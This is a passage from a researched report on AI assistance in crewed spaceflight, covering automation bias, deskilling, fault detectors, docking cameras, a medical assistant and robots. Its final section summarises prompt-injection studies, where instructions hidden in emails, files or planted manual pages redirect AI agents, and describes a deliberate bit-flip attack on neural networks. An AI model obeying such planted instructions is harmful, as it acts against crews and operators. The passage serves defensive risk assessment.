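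Manual skills can also fade when a machine does the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This suggests that astronauts preparing for a lunar landing need to practise working out where they are and what has broken, as well as using the control stick.

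*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that doctors' skills can fade within months of starting to use AI. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four centres in Poland began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was not a randomised experiment, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain part of the fall.

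### What happens as automation increases

A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, funded by NASA, combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted automation as greater if it did more of a given job or took on later stages of the work. The stages, in order, are gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

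In a training lecture, NASA illustrates these stages with a system like TCAS, the collision-avoidance system described in the previous section. At an early stage, the system might show the pilot all nearby aircraft, or only the most threatening one. At a later stage, it might offer a choice between climbing and turning left, or order a climb.

The meta-analysis measured each relationship with Kendall's τ. τ is +1 if a measure rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

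| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task while automation works | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Main task by hand after automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Second task while automation works | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

More automation generally helped while it worked but made human takeovers worse when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The results for workload and awareness were less consistent. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four.

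These numbers measure how consistent the effects were, not how large. An experiment in which people took one second longer to recover could have the same τ as one in which they crashed, so we cannot convert −0.34 into a value of r for the override model.

The effect was stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only interprets information with automation that also chooses or carries out actions. In these, τ was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The second figure appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, both involving the same group of researchers in Berlin. The other four have no result for manual work after a breakdown.

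If the finding is right, it complicates the four grades of authority used earlier. Software that reports a suspected cabin leak and software that recommends calling off the engine burn are both in the first grade, because both only advise. But the second chooses an action, and astronauts who get used to accepting its choices may be less ready to make their own. The meta-analysis recommends that people keep at least some part in choosing and carrying out actions if having to take over from the automation is a serious concern.

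### The dispute over professional crews

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer assistance. Awareness rose with automation instead of falling, and the researchers did not find the expected effects on workload or performance when something failed.

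In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. If they are right, we may learn little about a power plant or a spacecraft from the results of a simple laboratory task.

Four researchers, including three who had worked on the meta-analysis, replied in 2020 in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues conceded that their data had lacked professional operators in complex settings. But they pointed out that in the nuclear experiment a valve in the plant failed while the computer assistance kept working, and working assistance would be expected to help with a broken valve. To test the lumberjack effect, the assistance itself would have had to stop or give wrong instructions.

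They also objected that the measure of awareness showed whether operators knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew the current values. An astronaut might know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had only eight crews for each order of conditions, so it could have missed a real effect.

The reply convincingly identifies what the nuclear experiment did not test, but it doesn't show that the lumberjack effect occurs in professional crews. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the evidence from complex settings ambiguous. The nuclear result is still encouraging for spacecraft designers in one common case, where the equipment breaks and the assistant works, but the case where the assistant is wrong is harder.

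### Working without quick help from Earth

Automation on a distant spacecraft would partly replace advice from the ground, so researchers have also studied what happens when that advice comes late. The NASA simulations mentioned earlier, with delays of up to 300 seconds, included routine work, equipment failures and medical emergencies. Researchers ran each combination of scenario and delay in two versions, one resembling current space station operations and one that added planning and fault-management software, better displays and new communication procedures.

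Frank reports that the additions reduced workload and made it easier for crews and flight controllers to coordinate their activities. When the communication delay grew from 50 to 300 seconds, the crews' workload rose with present-day methods but stayed level or fell with the additions, which is promising for Mars missions. However, the teams received all the additions together, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from AI and how much from simpler changes such as text messages. Frank's summary doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the change in workload.

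*Impact of Communication Delays to and from the International Space Station* (Kintz, Chou and colleagues, 2016) describes a test with three astronauts on the station and 18 support staff on the ground. The test included ten tasks, four of them with a one-way delay of 50 seconds. Participants rated their communication and well-being as worse on the delayed tasks. The tasks were real, which is unusual in this research, but three astronauts are too few to show how crews in general would respond.

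Longer communication delays can also keep the ground team from completing its tasks. During a 21-day simulated mission, mission controllers completed all their tasks when communication was in real time but only 16.7% when there was a 20-minute one-way delay, according to *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (2025). A task designed around quick conversation may fail with such a delay however capable the controllers are, so the result reflects the design of the tasks as much as the controllers' ability.

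Parisi (2024) expects a round-trip communication delay of 4 to 14 seconds on Artemis missions to the Moon, compared with about 3 seconds on Apollo. Controllers can now correct an astronaut's mistake as it happens, but with a 14-second delay the astronaut may finish the step before the correction arrives. An onboard assistant could do this checking instead, if it recognises the mistake.

### What the water analyser's 88% measured

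The seven-month trial described at the start of this report is one of the few tests of such software with astronauts in space. *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station*, by Frank, Iverson and colleagues, describes it as an experiment in giving the crew management of selected systems. The astronauts also received diagrams, system summaries and data displays that crews do not normally have.

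The 88% is a joint success rate for the software and the crew. It covers only the water analyser, because the researchers had a reliable record of the right answers for it but not for the laptops. It does not show how well the software or the crew would have done alone, or whether a ground team would have done better.

Suppose the software is right with probability s. The crew accept right advice with probability a, and correct wrong advice with probability c. If rejecting right advice leads to failure, the joint success rate is

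$$J = sa + (1-s)c$$

Two different teams could both make the right decision 88% of the time. In one, the software is right 90% of the time, and the crew accept 96% of its right advice but catch only 16% of its errors. In the other, the software is right only 70% of the time, but the crew accept all its right advice and catch 60% of its errors. The second crew would be much safer with a dangerous assistant. Studies of automation bias therefore need to report the share of errors caught separately.

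The 88% rate is also uncertain, because the 22 uses of the software included the laptops and Frank does not say how many attempts the rate is based on. If it was 15 successes out of 17, for example, the true rate could be from about 64% to 98%, at 95% confidence. Managing a water analyser weeks ahead is also weak evidence of performance in an emergency.

### Assistants for diagnosing spacecraft faults

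Laboratory experiments come closer to emergencies. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had people supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system and deal with its faults. Some worked without help, and others had one of three aids. The first diagnosed the fault, the second also recommended what to do, and the third could also carry out the repair.

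The aids improved people's handling of faults and left them more attention for a second task, and the benefits depended on the degree of automation. When the researchers removed the aids, people who had used the most automated one had trouble working by hand. This was one of the two experiments behind the −0.90 in the meta-analysis. Automation bias appeared with all three aids, so restricting an assistant to diagnosis may preserve manual skills without stopping people from believing a wrong diagnosis.

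The meta-analysis lists *Automated Fault-Management in a Simulated Spaceflight Micro-World* (2002), by Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, among the studies that did not find the trade-off. It also includes what appears to be an early version of results from Li, Wickens and colleagues, who studied people controlling a simulated robotic arm. In that version, more automation consistently improved routine work and lowered workload, but it also consistently reduced awareness.

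Training can make people check an automated aid more carefully. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some trainees experience failures of their diagnostic aid and only warned the others that it could fail. Those who had seen it fail checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, although some people in the experiment still accepted a wrong one. Instructors could give a crew the same experience by planting wrong answers in an assistant during training and telling the crew afterwards which ones were wrong.

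Daphne-AT, a newer assistant from Texas A&M University, monitors life-support readings, suggests possible causes of an anomaly, and finds the procedures for treating it. Its developers have tested it with people in a laboratory and in NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a sealed habitat at Johnson Space Center where four volunteers live for about 45 days at a time.

HERA allows researchers to include isolation, teamwork and a busy schedule, which most laboratory tests leave out. But four missions provide only four crews. If an assistant made no difference, the probability that all four crews would do better with it than without it by chance would be (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. Even a perfect result would therefore just miss the usual 5% standard for a result about whole crews. Measuring individuals gives more data, but people in one crew influence each other, so the measurements are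 not independent.

*Human Factors Experiment Design Process* (Ulusoy, Reisman and Kaufman, 2024) describes the design of an experiment on maintaining a deep-space habitat with autonomous agents.

### Wrong advice from language models

Older experiments mostly used aids that raised an alarm or named a fault. A language model can also explain its answer fluently, which might help people spot a mistake or might make the mistake more persuasive. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that researchers established the classic effects with trained operators doing narrowly defined work. It is still unclear whether generative AI makes these effects stronger, weaker or different.

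A randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan suggests that automation bias also affects doctors using large language models. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave the doctors 75 minutes to work through six written cases. One group could consult correct advice from ChatGPT on every case. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

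The doctors with correct advice scored 85% on average, and those with some wrong advice scored 73%. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so general training did not prevent the effect. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better without AI advice.

Explanations may not stop people from relying on a model's wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. When the model explained its answers, people relied on them more, whether they were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

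This supports the control, suggested earlier, of having the habitat's maintenance assistant show the original page of the procedure beside its answer. An astronaut can then compare the valve number on the page with the one in the answer. A longer explanation would not provide an independent check, and it might do harm. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

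In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with or without a model's help. When the model began an answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. A crew would benefit only if the assistant expressed doubt mainly when it was likely to be wrong. If it sounded confident about an unfamiliar fault, the lack of a warning could mislead them.

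Accurate warnings help only if people are willing to use the system. In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) distinguish overtrust, in which people rely on automation where it is unsuitable, from undertrust, in which they reject automation that works. They write that people often assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly after an error. One pilot in a study they cite thought that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch a system off. The aim is for trust to match the system's reliability at a particular task, which is harder than increasing trust.

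### What astronauts say they want

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026) reports a survey of people who might have to use such systems. In 2025, Anderson invited 73 people in NASA's astronaut office and 50 in its analog astronaut office, whose members take part in simulated missions. Twenty-seven began the survey and 25 finished it. Seventeen of the 27 were analog astronauts and eight had flown in space.

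None of the 27 respondents preferred AI that makes decisions fully autonomously. Sixteen preferred collaboration between people and AI, and 14 preferred that people make the decisions and use AI as a tool. They could evidently choose more than one answer.

The survey then described four situations: managing life support, doing routine checks, repairing a failed carbon dioxide scrubber while the backup runs, and responding to a hole made by a micrometeorite. The most popular role for AI was an assistant that executes commands under supervision, although preferences varied between situations. Respondents wanted greater reliability in more dangerous situations, and in one situation 92% wanted the AI to be error-free at least 99% of the time. Up to 84% wanted its decisions to be fully explainable. Nearly all wanted a human override to be always available, and everyone who finished the survey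 wanted to help develop and train the AI they would fly with.

Anderson gives a margin of error of about 17.6 percentage points. The finding that nobody preferred full autonomy needs a different calculation. If the 27 respondents were a random sample of the 123, up to 11 of the 123 (9%) could favour full autonomy and there would still be at least a 5% chance that the sample missed them all. But the respondents volunteered, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply, which no margin of error would correct for.

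The written comments show more disagreement than the percentages. One respondent would be more comfortable with a system that demonstrably outperformed people, even if it could not explain every decision. Another wrote that a crewmate who misled others as confidently as current AI would never be allowed to fly. A third said that the answers about risk depended on whether a person could step in before the AI's action did permanent damage. This last comment is again about time to effect, which a question about "emergencies" in general does not take into account.

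Designers can learn from stated preferences what crews would accept, what worries them and what they would want to practise, but not which design is safest or how the same people would behave in an emergency. In the nuclear experiment, operators felt more out of touch at higher degrees of automation, but the researchers measured no drop in performance. The respondents' wish for explanations is reasonable, but Kim and Vaughan's experiment suggests that explanations could make them accept more wrong answers.

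### From short experiments to a Mars mission

Many of these studies are too small to detect differences that would matter to a crew. If people recover from 90% of failures with one assistant and 70% with another, researchers would need about 62 people in each group, each facing one failure, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That makes 124 people, and Anderson invited only 123. Testing each person several times would reduce the number needed, but people expect another failure after the first, so later ones would not surprise them.

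This is one reason researchers use students. The meta-analysis found no sign that experts were less affected than students, but only three of its experiments used experts, so it could easily have missed a difference. Astronauts know their equipment far better than a student who has practised for a few hours, and might notice a strange recommendation sooner, but they might also trust a familiar system more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission addresses this problem by combining data from licensed operators, formerly licensed operators and novices. NASA could do something similar with astronauts, flight controllers and students, and check whether the three groups make the same mistakes.

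Low stakes could bias the results in either direction. A student loses nothing by accepting a wrong answer, so has less reason to check it than an astronaut who might die. But emergencies leave little time to check, and Hobbs and colleagues note that people with a very high workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they do not trust it.

The error rate is also unrealistically high. In the trial with doctors, the advice for one group was wrong in half the cases. An assistant on a real mission might be wrong once in 200 answers. A crew that consulted it once a day would then get a wrong answer about every six or seven months, and by then checking might seem pointless. Experiments with frequent errors could therefore underestimate automation bias on a long flight.

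Most laboratory sessions last a few hours, a HERA mission lasts 45 days, and a Mars mission could last three years. On a long flight, crews have more time to lose skills and form habits of trust. Researchers could study both on the space station by giving astronauts the same kinds of simulated fault early, midway and late in a six-month stay. The astronauts would work with an assistant that is occasionally wrong, and researchers would measure how often they catch its errors and how long they take. The tests would have to run on a training computer so that a wrong command could not reach the station's equipment.

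## Tests of AI systems intended for crewed spacecraft

The experiments in the previous section mostly measured people, and researchers often planted the machine's errors. Developers have to test the AI system itself to learn how often it would be wrong on a mission, and they have done so in three settings.

| Setting | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, including simulation and recorded data | Fault detectors, docking cameras, a medical assistant, a robot that fetches a bag | Conditions differ from those in flight |
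| Analogue habitat, a place on Earth that resembles a space habitat | Fault detection in an Antarctic greenhouse | Few crews, and few faults with a known right answer |
| Flight | A free-flying robot and talking assistants on space stations | Few trials, on tasks chosen to be safe |

Nearly all the error rates come from the laboratory.

### Finding faults in telemetry

The largest public test for fault detectors is the *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (2024). It contains years of real readings from uncrewed satellites, in which experts have marked the anomalies. Detectors are scored on recall, the share of anomalies they catch, and precision, the share of their alarms that are right. The benchmark lowers the precision score of a detector that flags long stretches of normal operation.

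*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs no examples of past faults. For the first satellite mission, whose readings were fairly steady, a neural network learned to compress and reconstruct a month of data. The software treated new readings as suspicious if the network reconstructed them badly. The second mission's readings varied much more, so the software grouped them into typical operating states and looked for readings far from any group. For both missions, the software retrained every month on the previous month's data.

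In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026) tested other detectors, including neural networks trained on labelled anomalies, on data from the same two missions. The two teams divided the data differently, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

| Detector | Recall, mission 1 | Precision, mission 1 | Recall, mission 2 | Precision, mission 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
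| Monthly retraining (Alcarria and colleagues) | 41% | 85% | 62% | 72% |
| Graph attention network (Nguyen and colleagues) | 63% | 83% | 62% | 15% |
| Multiscale convolutional network (Nguyen and colleagues) | 53% | 62% | 69% | 24% |

Every detector in the table missed at least 31% of the anomalies. The graph attention network did best of Nguyen's five detectors on the first mission, but on the second about six out of seven of its alarms were false, possibly because that mission had only 31 anomalies but 613 harmless rare events, such as unusual but planned operations. A detector that flags anything unusual will have trouble telling the two apart. A crewed spacecraft would also produce many unusual but harmless events, since people open hatches, exercise and move equipment.

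Researchers usually combine precision (P) and recall (R) into one score:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

Both teams set β in the F-score to 0.5, which gives more weight to precision, because false alarms waste engineers' time. The monthly detector's scores on the two missions were then almost the same, at 0.700 and 0.698. If we set β to 2, which gives more weight to catching faults, the scores become 0.46 and 0.64. The usual setting therefore obscures a difference in fault detection that would matter a great deal to a crew, because a missed fault can kill them.

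Accuracy can be even more misleading. On a small set of channels from the first mission, the graph attention network had the highest accuracy of the five detectors, 90%, but its recall was only about 1%. The paper's formula would also give an accuracy of about 1%, so the 90% is probably the share of individual readings it classified correctly. Almost all of those readings were normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would also score well.

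The monthly detector has problems that its scores do not reflect. If a pump wears out slowly, a model retrained every month may treat the worsening readings as normal. Each retraining also produces a new model, and under NASA's standard for flight history, the old model's record could not count towards the new one's. Alcarria and colleagues chose the type of model for each mission after analysing that mission's complete record. They say they did not use this analysis to tune the settings, but the model type could not be chosen this way for a new spacecraft, which has no complete record.

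The benchmark's test data also contain few anomalies, 55 for one mission and 9 for the other. A detector that caught all 9 could still miss up to 28% of similar anomalies, at 95% confidence.

Computing power is less of an obstacle. In *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey (2026) cut a detector's working memory by 97%, to 59 kilobytes, and its score (again with β at 0.5) fell only from 92.7% to 88.8%. The smaller detector would use about 0.4% of a typical miniature satellite's memory, so a crewed ship could easily run one without contact with Earth.

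Fault detection is harder to score on life-support data. *Unraveling Anomalies in Time* (2024) analysed a year of telemetry from EDEN ISS, a greenhouse in Antarctica built to test how crews could grow food in space. The researchers had no clear definition of an unhealthy system and no record of which readings were faulty. Their software could sort unusual episodes into types, but without such a record nobody could tell how many faults it missed. The same would be true of the hypothetical habitat's air equipment in its first months, when faults are most common.

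### Why most alarms are false when faults are rare

Suppose a detector catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks where nothing is wrong. If one check in 10,000 contains a fault, the probability that an alarm is right, calculated as for the sepsis model, is

$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0098$$

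or about 1%. A million such checks would contain 100 faults. The detector would catch 99 of them, but it would also raise 9,999 false alarms.

Serious faults on spacecraft are rare. Goetze and colleagues cite a study that found fewer than 200 critical anomalies across seven spacecraft in over a decade, or fewer than three per spacecraft per year.

The trouble the false alarms cause depends on how often the detector checks. One check an hour would produce about 88 false alarms a year, three times the number of Class 2 alarms on the space station. That would be annoying but perhaps bearable. If the detector checked 1,000 channels separately every hour, it would raise ten false alarms an hour, and the crew would probably switch it off.

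Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last 1% of faults. Even if the detector caught every fault, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000 would make about half of them correct. Designers could get a similar result by requiring two detectors to agree. If the detectors' errors were independent, about half of the joint alarms would be correct, and the pair would still catch 98% of faults. But detectors trained on the same data would share some errors, so the benefit would be smaller.

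*Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (2018) reports that in an early trial on NASA spacecraft, the system processed over a million telemetry values a day. False alarms were a major obstacle to making it central to engineers' work, and investigating even a couple of them could put users off. *Machine Learning for Reliability Engineering and Safety Applications* (2020) makes the same point about operators on the ground. Four astronauts would have much less time for such investigations than control-room staff.

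### Docking cameras and the gap between synthetic and real images

A docking computer can use a camera to estimate a target's position and orientation. Developers usually train the software on computer-generated images because it is nearly impossible to collect thousands of photographs of a spacecraft in orbit, each labelled with the spacecraft's exact position.

ESA and Stanford University ran a competition in 2019 that measured how well this training carries over. Kisantal, Sharma and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge*. The teams trained their software on 12,000 synthetic images of a satellite. The organisers then tested it on about 3,000 new synthetic images and 300 photographs of a full-size model in a laboratory. For each image, they calculated

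$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{position error}}{\text{distance to target}} + \text{angle error in radians}$$

The winning team, from the University of Adelaide, had an average error of 0.009 on synthetic images and 0.375 on photographs, 40 times higher. If the error were entirely in the angle, that would be an increase from half a degree to 21 degrees. The runner-up, from the Swiss university EPFL, averaged 0.022 on synthetic images and 0.114 on photographs. An agency that chose its docking software by the synthetic score would therefore have picked the program that was much less accurate on photographs.

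An average can also hide how the software fails. Errors of a few degrees in every image might be tolerable, because a navigation filter can smooth them out. Software that is nearly always right but occasionally reports the target as upside down is more dangerous, unless another instrument detects the mistake.

The organisers later made a larger set, SPEED+, with 60,000 synthetic images and 9,531 photographs of the model under lamps that imitated direct sunlight and light reflected from the Earth. Some of the best teams in the second competition reduced the gap by adapting their software to the photographs without using the correct answers. That could work for a space station that many craft visit. It would help less with a landing near the Moon's south pole, where the first good close-up pictures may arrive during the descent. Docking is also easier because engineers can put markers of a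 known shape on the target, while a lander has to interpret the terrain below it.

### The NASA–Google medical assistant

Google and NASA are developing the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, a system that would help an astronaut diagnose and treat a sick crewmate when doctors on Earth cannot answer quickly. In *NASA and Google developed an AI medical assistant to keep astronauts healthy*, Jacobs reports a diagnostic accuracy of 88% for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for flank pain (pain in the side, often from a kidney stone). The Jerusalem Post attributes the same numbers to NASA presentations.

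In the NASA slides *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation*, Nelson, Al and colleagues (2025) report testing an assistant with the kind of practical examination that medical students take. Examiners award marks for how a candidate takes a history, examines the patient, reasons about causes and plans treatment. A score of 74% on the flank pain case therefore means that the assistant earned 74% of the marks for that case, not that it would correctly diagnose 74% of patients with flank pain.

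The test used three cases, and three doctors graded them: an anaesthetist, a gynaecologist, and an internal medicine specialist who had been an astronaut. The assistant ran on Llama 3.1, a language model Meta released in 2024. The slides do not mention Google, but Jacobs writes that the assistant runs on Google's cloud platform, which also offers other companies' models. Kelly (2025) writes in *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* that the first trials covered a wide range of medical scenarios, but does not give a number.

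Correlations between graders ranged from 0.74 to over 0.99, which means they largely ranked performances in the same order. Their scores could still have differed, because two graders would correlate perfectly even if one always gave 20 points less.

A total score also does not show which marks the assistant lost. Forgetting to ask when the pain began is a smaller mistake than recommending a drug the patient is allergic to. No doctor or astronaut took the same test, so we cannot tell whether 74% is better than a crew medical officer would score with a good manual. The team lists bias and the importance of the prompt (the model's written instructions) among its lessons. A newer model would probably score higher, but changing the model or the prompt means testing again.

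The assistant also relies on an astronaut to examine the patient and describe what they find. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave ten medical scenarios to language models and to 1,298 members of the public. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in under 35%, no better than people who used their usual sources, such as a search engine. Those using the models often left out important details or missed the right suggestion. A trained crew medical officer should do better than the general public, but the study shows why NASA needs to test the assistant together with its users.

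### Robots inside a habitat

The two organisations are also working on a robot that could bring medical equipment to a sick astronaut. Infobae's *Google y la NASA desarrollan un robot* (2026) reports that it could also organise tools, do maintenance, take vital signs and help with simple ultrasound scans. Its software would run on a small onboard computer, without a link to Earth.

TechRadar's *Google is building NASA a robot doctor* reports that, in early laboratory trials, the robot succeeded 85% of the time when it had to find and move a medical bag. The figure comes from Jim Kelly, the Google vice-president who wrote about the medical assistant. NASA declined to give TechRadar details of the project. The figure is hard to interpret without the number of trials. At 95% confidence, 17 successes in 20 attempts would put the robot's true success rate between 62% and 97%, while 170 in 200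 would put it between 79% and 90%.

Fetching the bag is only the first step of the job. If the robot also had to open the bag, take out the ultrasound probe and hold it in place, with an 85% chance of success at each of the four steps, it would complete the whole job only 52% of the time. Allowing a second attempt at fetching the bag would raise the success rate for that step to about 98% if the attempts were independent. But a robot that cannot recognise a bag behind a strap will probably fail the second time for the same reason. Failures also differ in severity, since an astronaut can pick up a dropped bag, but a robot that presses a probe too hard against an injured person could hurt them.

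NASA's Johnson Space Center tests robots in a mock-up of a habitat called iMETRO. According to NASA, a robot controlled by PickNik's software has passed cargo bags through a hatch there and put them into storage bins. Natarajan reports in *Rice and NASA launch world's first open-source remote space robotics simulator* that NASA and Rice University released a free simulation of the facility in 2026. The simulation lets outside teams run far more trials than they could with a real robot. However, the bags in the mock-up rest under Earth's gravity, while in orbit they would float and swing.

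Many new robots use a model that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into movements. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential one from the company Physical Intelligence, which combines a model already trained on images and text with a component that produces smooth motions. Such models can attempt many tasks, but making them reliable at one takes considerable work. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), engineers at Siemens adapted a later version of π0 to put transparent bags of accessories into cardboard packages. This single job required repeated rounds of training and factory trials. A spacecraft's developers could do the same before launch for a medical bag, but not for an object they didn't expect the robot to handle.

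Learned software has also helped control Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres across that flies around inside the space station using fans. In an experiment described by Stanford University (2025), a neural network suggested a first draft of the robot's path. Conventional software then refined it and enforced all the safety limits, such as a minimum distance from walls. A bad draft could therefore have wasted time but should not have caused a collision.

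Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025) report in *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* that a neural network's draft trajectories reduced the number of refining steps by 60% when a free-flying robot had to rotate and by 50% when it had to avoid obstacles like those in the training data. According to TUN's *AI Helps Free-Flying NASA Robot Navigate the Space Station*, the team first tested the software on a robot floating over a granite table at NASA's Ames Research Center. During the tests on the station, operators in Houston relayed the commands, and the astronauts stayed out of the way.

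The US Naval Research Laboratory gave more direct control of Astrobee's movements to a controller that had learned by trial and error in simulation. According to GovCIO Media's *NRL Demonstrates First Reinforcement Learning Robot Control in Space*, the robot would return to its standard controller if its position or orientation drifted too far from the plan. Both experiments are good evidence that learned software can work in weightlessness inside a crewed spacecraft, with other software limiting its mistakes, but they do not show how it would behave in a smoky cabin with people hurrying past.

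### Talking assistants and language models that fly

Astronauts have tried talking assistants on two space stations. In November 2018, Alexander Gerst spent about 90 minutes with CIMON, a floating ball with a screen for a face, which Airbus and IBM had built for the German space agency. It recognised him, took pictures and displayed instructions for an experiment. It also kept talking about music after he asked it to stop playing a song. Its language software ran on servers in Germany, so the design would be of little use at Mars. In 2025, a crew on China's Tiangong station used Wukong AI, which is based on a large language model, to help prepare for and carry out a spacewalk, according to the news agency Xinhua. These trials show that astronauts can work with an assistant in orbit, but they do not establish how often its answers are right.

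In *Language Models Are Spacecraft Operators* (2024), Rodriguez-Fernandez, Carrasco and colleagues entered a language model in a spacecraft-steering competition based on Kerbal Space Program, a computer game with fairly realistic orbital physics. The model had to chase a satellite that was trying to escape. At each step, ordinary software described the positions and speeds of both craft in words, and the model replied with an engine setting. The researchers improved its play with worked examples and extra training, and it came second.

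The result is surprisingly good for a system trained mainly on text, but the other entrants were competition programs, not trained pilots or flight software, and the game's spacecraft had no crew. A model may also take seconds to answer, which is acceptable in a long orbital chase but not in the last moments of a landing. Ordinary guidance software already solves such problems quickly and predictably, so a language model is more likely to be useful for planning and explaining.

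The routes Claude planned for the Perseverance rover in December 2025 are the best example of such planning in operation. The rover drove about 210 metres on one day and 246 on another. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory first ran the commands through a simulation of the rover and reviewed the route. They made small changes, partly because ground-level images showed sand ripples that Claude had not seen in the orbital images. Two drives are too few to judge reliability, and the rover could wait safely while people checked the plan.

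### Radiation faults and attacks

When radiation flips a bit in a neural network's memory, the effect depends on which bit it is. Computers often store each of a network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in 32 bits, eight of which set the scale of the number. Flipping the highest of those eight turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the lowest of the 32 bits changes the weight by less than one part in a million.

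Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, simulated bit flips in 19 image-recognition networks. In most of them, flipping one particular bit reduced accuracy by over 90%. They estimated that 40% to 50% of a network's weights had at least one bit whose flip would reduce accuracy by more than 10%.

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) compared random and deliberate bit flips in a network that stored its weights in a more compact form, which limits how much one flip can change a weight. Flipping 100 bits at random reduced the network's accuracy by less than 1%. Flipping 13 carefully chosen bits out of 93 million reduced it from about 70% to 0.1%, no better than guessing. A network could therefore appear very robust in a test with simulated radiation and still be vulnerable to an attacker with access to its memory.

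Error-correcting memory and a protected copy of the weights help against both radiation and attackers. Software can also reject numbers outside the range seen in training. To help against an attacker, the protected copy must be digitally signed and stored where whoever altered the original can't reach it.

Engineers also test hardware by firing particles at it. Google reported in 2025 that an AI chip it was testing for satellites had no permanent failures in a proton beam, even at the highest dose tried. The chip's memory began to behave irregularly at nearly three times the dose expected over five years in low Earth orbit. Crews bound for Mars would also be exposed to heavier particles, whose effects a proton beam does not fully reproduce.

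*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how often AI agents doing office tasks follow hostile instructions hidden in the emails, files and web pages they read. The attacks succeeded against the best agents in just under 25% of cases, and in 8% when a second program screened the text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks got past most of the defences over 90% of the time, although almost no attacks had succeeded against most of them in their original tests.

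Newer models resist these attacks better, but not completely. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that single attempts succeeded about 5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 in one demanding test, and that about a third of attacks succeeded within ten attempts. At these rates, one planted page in a spacecraft manual would usually fail, but a contractor who could plant many pages would have a good chance of success. The tests involved office and coding work, so the rates for a maintenance assistant could be quite different. Restricting the assistant to approved documents and giving it no power to issue commands, as proposed earlier, reduces both the chance of an attack and the harm from a successful one.

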